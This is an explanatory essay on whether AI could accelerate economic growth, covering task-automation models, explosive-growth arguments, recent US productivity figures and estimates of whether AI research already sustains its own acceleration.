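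Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over another task. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing. Further improvements in those tasks would then have added little to growth. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent.

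Growth may have stayed steady because better machines push capital's share down while new automation pushes it up, and the growth rate changes little as long as the two effects roughly balance. Capital's share was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000, and 42 percent in 2023. The effects may not stay balanced, and the recent rise suggests that the effect of automation has been larger.

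The precise figures are not very reliable. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead over people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1, and most of the result disappears. Changing σ matters less. With σ at 0.1, the share of growth lost falls to 57 percent. With σ at 0.5, it rises above 100 percent, meaning productivity would have fallen.

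### Did each new technology keep growth from falling?

Both explanations support the view that new technologies sustained growth rather than speeding it up. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a new tool that makes research or production easier may only offset that growing difficulty. If weak links limit output, each wave of automation adds less to growth as the tasks it covers become cheap, so another wave is needed to sustain growth.

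Jones and Tonetti's experiment quantifies this possibility, but it stops all new automation for 73 years, so it does not show what growth would have been without one technology, such as the computer. Engineers who lacked computers would probably have put more effort into mechanical or electrical controls, and some of the growth would have survived. Ignoring such substitutes overstates the importance of any one technology. The experiment also understates the loss because it assumes that machines would have improved as fast as they did, although inventors have less reason to improve machines that cannot be put to new uses.

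Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find makes it more believable that modern technologies together kept growth from falling. Aviation alone added too little to have kept growth steady.

### How AI could restore an old feedback

Davidson dates the end of the old feedback between population and ideas to about 1880, when birth rates in developed countries began to fall even though incomes were rising. Growth at the frontier settled near 2 percent around the same time, as the theory implies, but the timing alone doesn't prove the theory.

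He argues that sufficiently advanced AI would restore the feedback loop. If machines could do research and all other work, more output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas and more output, regardless of how many children people had.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Today, extra equipment soon becomes less useful because there are not enough workers to operate it, just as a second lathe is of little use to a machinist who already has one. If machines could do the machinist's job as well, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Growth would then be:

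growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and produces 0.4 dollars of output per dollar of capital, roughly as the American economy does now. It grows 3 percent a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11 percent, and a second doubling raises it to 27 percent. A third would take growth well past 30 percent a year, Davidson's threshold for "explosive" growth. In this hypothetical economy, every improvement in technology permanently raises the growth rate, whereas in today's economy it raises only the level of output.

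Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about production in their review of economic models of AI. If machines did all the work of making things, including more machines, growth would rise dramatically in almost all of the models. Automating research alone would speed up that change but might not be enough to start it.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that much less than full automation could be enough to make growth explode. In their model, progress in each research sector helps the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produced runaway growth within six years.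 They add that bottlenecks do not change the result if machines take over tasks fast enough, but whether machines will do so is disputed.

No frontier economy has ever grown by close to 30 percent a year, and Davidson found the case for explosive growth plausible rather than compelling. His estimates also allow for stagnation. If AI cannot replace researchers, he expects slower population growth to reduce income growth to below 2 percent.

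### Simulations with a slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti also used their task model to consider future growth. They assumed that ideas improve both machines and people, and that machines gradually take over tasks in research as well as production. In the model, more automation leads to more ideas, which lead to further automation.

In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti tried three versions, in which people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, gradually lose nearly all of them, or lose every task at some date. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth falls towards 0.5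 percent in the first version and rises to infinity in the last.

The fast scenario assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Even in this scenario, weak links delay the explosion by about four decades.

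The two scenarios differ so much because of a single number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. It is approximately:

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + 1.43 × rate of automation) / growth of output

If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φ / (1 − Φ) times the rate of population growth. Φ is about 2 in the fast scenario and 0.95 in the slow one. With population growing by 1 percent a year, output in the slow scenario would eventually grow by 19 percent a year, but reaching that rate would take much longer than a century.

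Because Φ is so close to 1, the long-run forecast is extremely sensitive to the data. If ChatGPT's estimate of past automation is twice the true rate, the approximate formula gives a Φ of about 0.57, and long-run growth is 1.3 percent instead of 19 percent. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive, because growth changes slowly for any Φ near or below 1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, explains why such simulations are unlikely to persuade people who expect rapid growth. He was writing about an earlier version of the model, but his main objections also apply to the later one. He objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas firms would have a strong incentive to direct research at the tasks holding back output. This objection is strong because the tasks not yet automated earn a growing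 share of income, and so does anyone who automates them. It weakens the case for delay but doesn't remove it, since some tasks may stay hard to automate however much firms spend on them.

Coey also objects that the model does not distinguish AI research from other research, so AI cannot improve itself faster than other technologies improve. The model by Davidson and colleagues has the separate research sectors he asked for, and it produces much faster growth. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which firms could produce through investment. The existing model already allows machines to replace people completely at a task, so digital workers would mainly make this happen sooner.

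His broadest criticism is that Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of automation from past decades, while the last three to five years may have brought a real change. The fast scenario is meant to allow for this, but it is based on what happened in one industry before modern AI. Neither scenario predicts which tasks AI will be able to do in 2035.

### American productivity since 2022

Output per hour in the United States has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson, compared with about 1.5 percent during the 2010s. If the 0.7-point difference lasted ten years, it would raise GDP per person by about 7 percent, a substantial gain but smaller than those from earlier general-purpose technologies.

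Syverson gives several reasons for not crediting AI yet. The acceleration began when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. More people changed jobs and started businesses during the pandemic, and the timing of those changes fits the acceleration better. AI could still have begun to contribute later, since investment in it was large enough by 2025 to be obvious in the national accounts.

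Syverson also found that industries in which more firms had adopted AI by 2025 tended to have larger increases in their contributions to productivity growth after 2019, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retailing was the main exception, because it improved a lot while using little AI. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns against dropping an industry because it does not fit. His J-curve also means that firms could be investing in AI in ways whose benefits do not yet appear in the statistics.

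Newer figures are inconclusive. US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly rates vary widely, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1 percent. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019.

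The bureau also raised its estimates of productivity growth to 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish news report in Parkiet. Productivity growth therefore slowed between 2024 and 2026, while firms were adopting AI quickly. It would probably have risen if AI were already its main cause, though three years are too few to show a trend. Total output rose by 2.3 percent in the latest year, well below the starting growth rate in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario.

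Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower labour's share if it advanced faster than machines improved. But capital's share rose between 2000 and 2023, mostly before firms used much AI, so the new low is not clear evidence that AI is the cause.

### Does AI research already sustain its own acceleration?

A speed-up might appear in AI research long before it reached national productivity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined whether better AI now improves the next generation of AI enough to keep progress accelerating without more researchers or computing power.

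Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to measure the strength of this loop:

strength = algorithmic gain from extra research × capability gain from better algorithms × extra research from more capable AI

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. The calculation uses 1 for the first number, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems, and past results imply a value of 6.5 for the second number. The third number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make AI research more than about 15 percent more productive.

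The actual productivity gain has been an estimated 9 percent for each point of improvement in a model's score. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI made them about four times as productive in 2026. The best Claude model in the comparison scored 16 points higher than the one released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any benefit. A gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold.

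That means the strength of the loop is a little under 0.6. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of almost 0.6 percent, which leads to another of about 0.3 percent, and so on until the effect fades. The total improvement, including the first 1 percent, is more than 2 percent. AI can therefore speed up its own development considerably without making the acceleration self-sustaining.

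Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and both the 9 percent and the 15 percent could be wrong. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR, each point added only about 4 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is rising tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop might already be strong enough. Research effort has probably grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up, but AI companies have not published the figures needed to check.

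The loop also seems to be getting stronger. By Anthropic's assessment, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI probably wouldn't have shifted so much computing power to a tool that didn't help, but the increase shows how much it uses AI, not how much faster its research advances.

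Weak links can limit AI research as well. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing power, training still needs half as much as before, and progress stalls until someone improves the other process. Experiments can also be a bottleneck, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Some algorithms bring large gains only when developers also train much larger models, so better ideas alone may not be enough.

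Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might leave the rest of the economy growing at its old rate for some time. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is most likely to improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.
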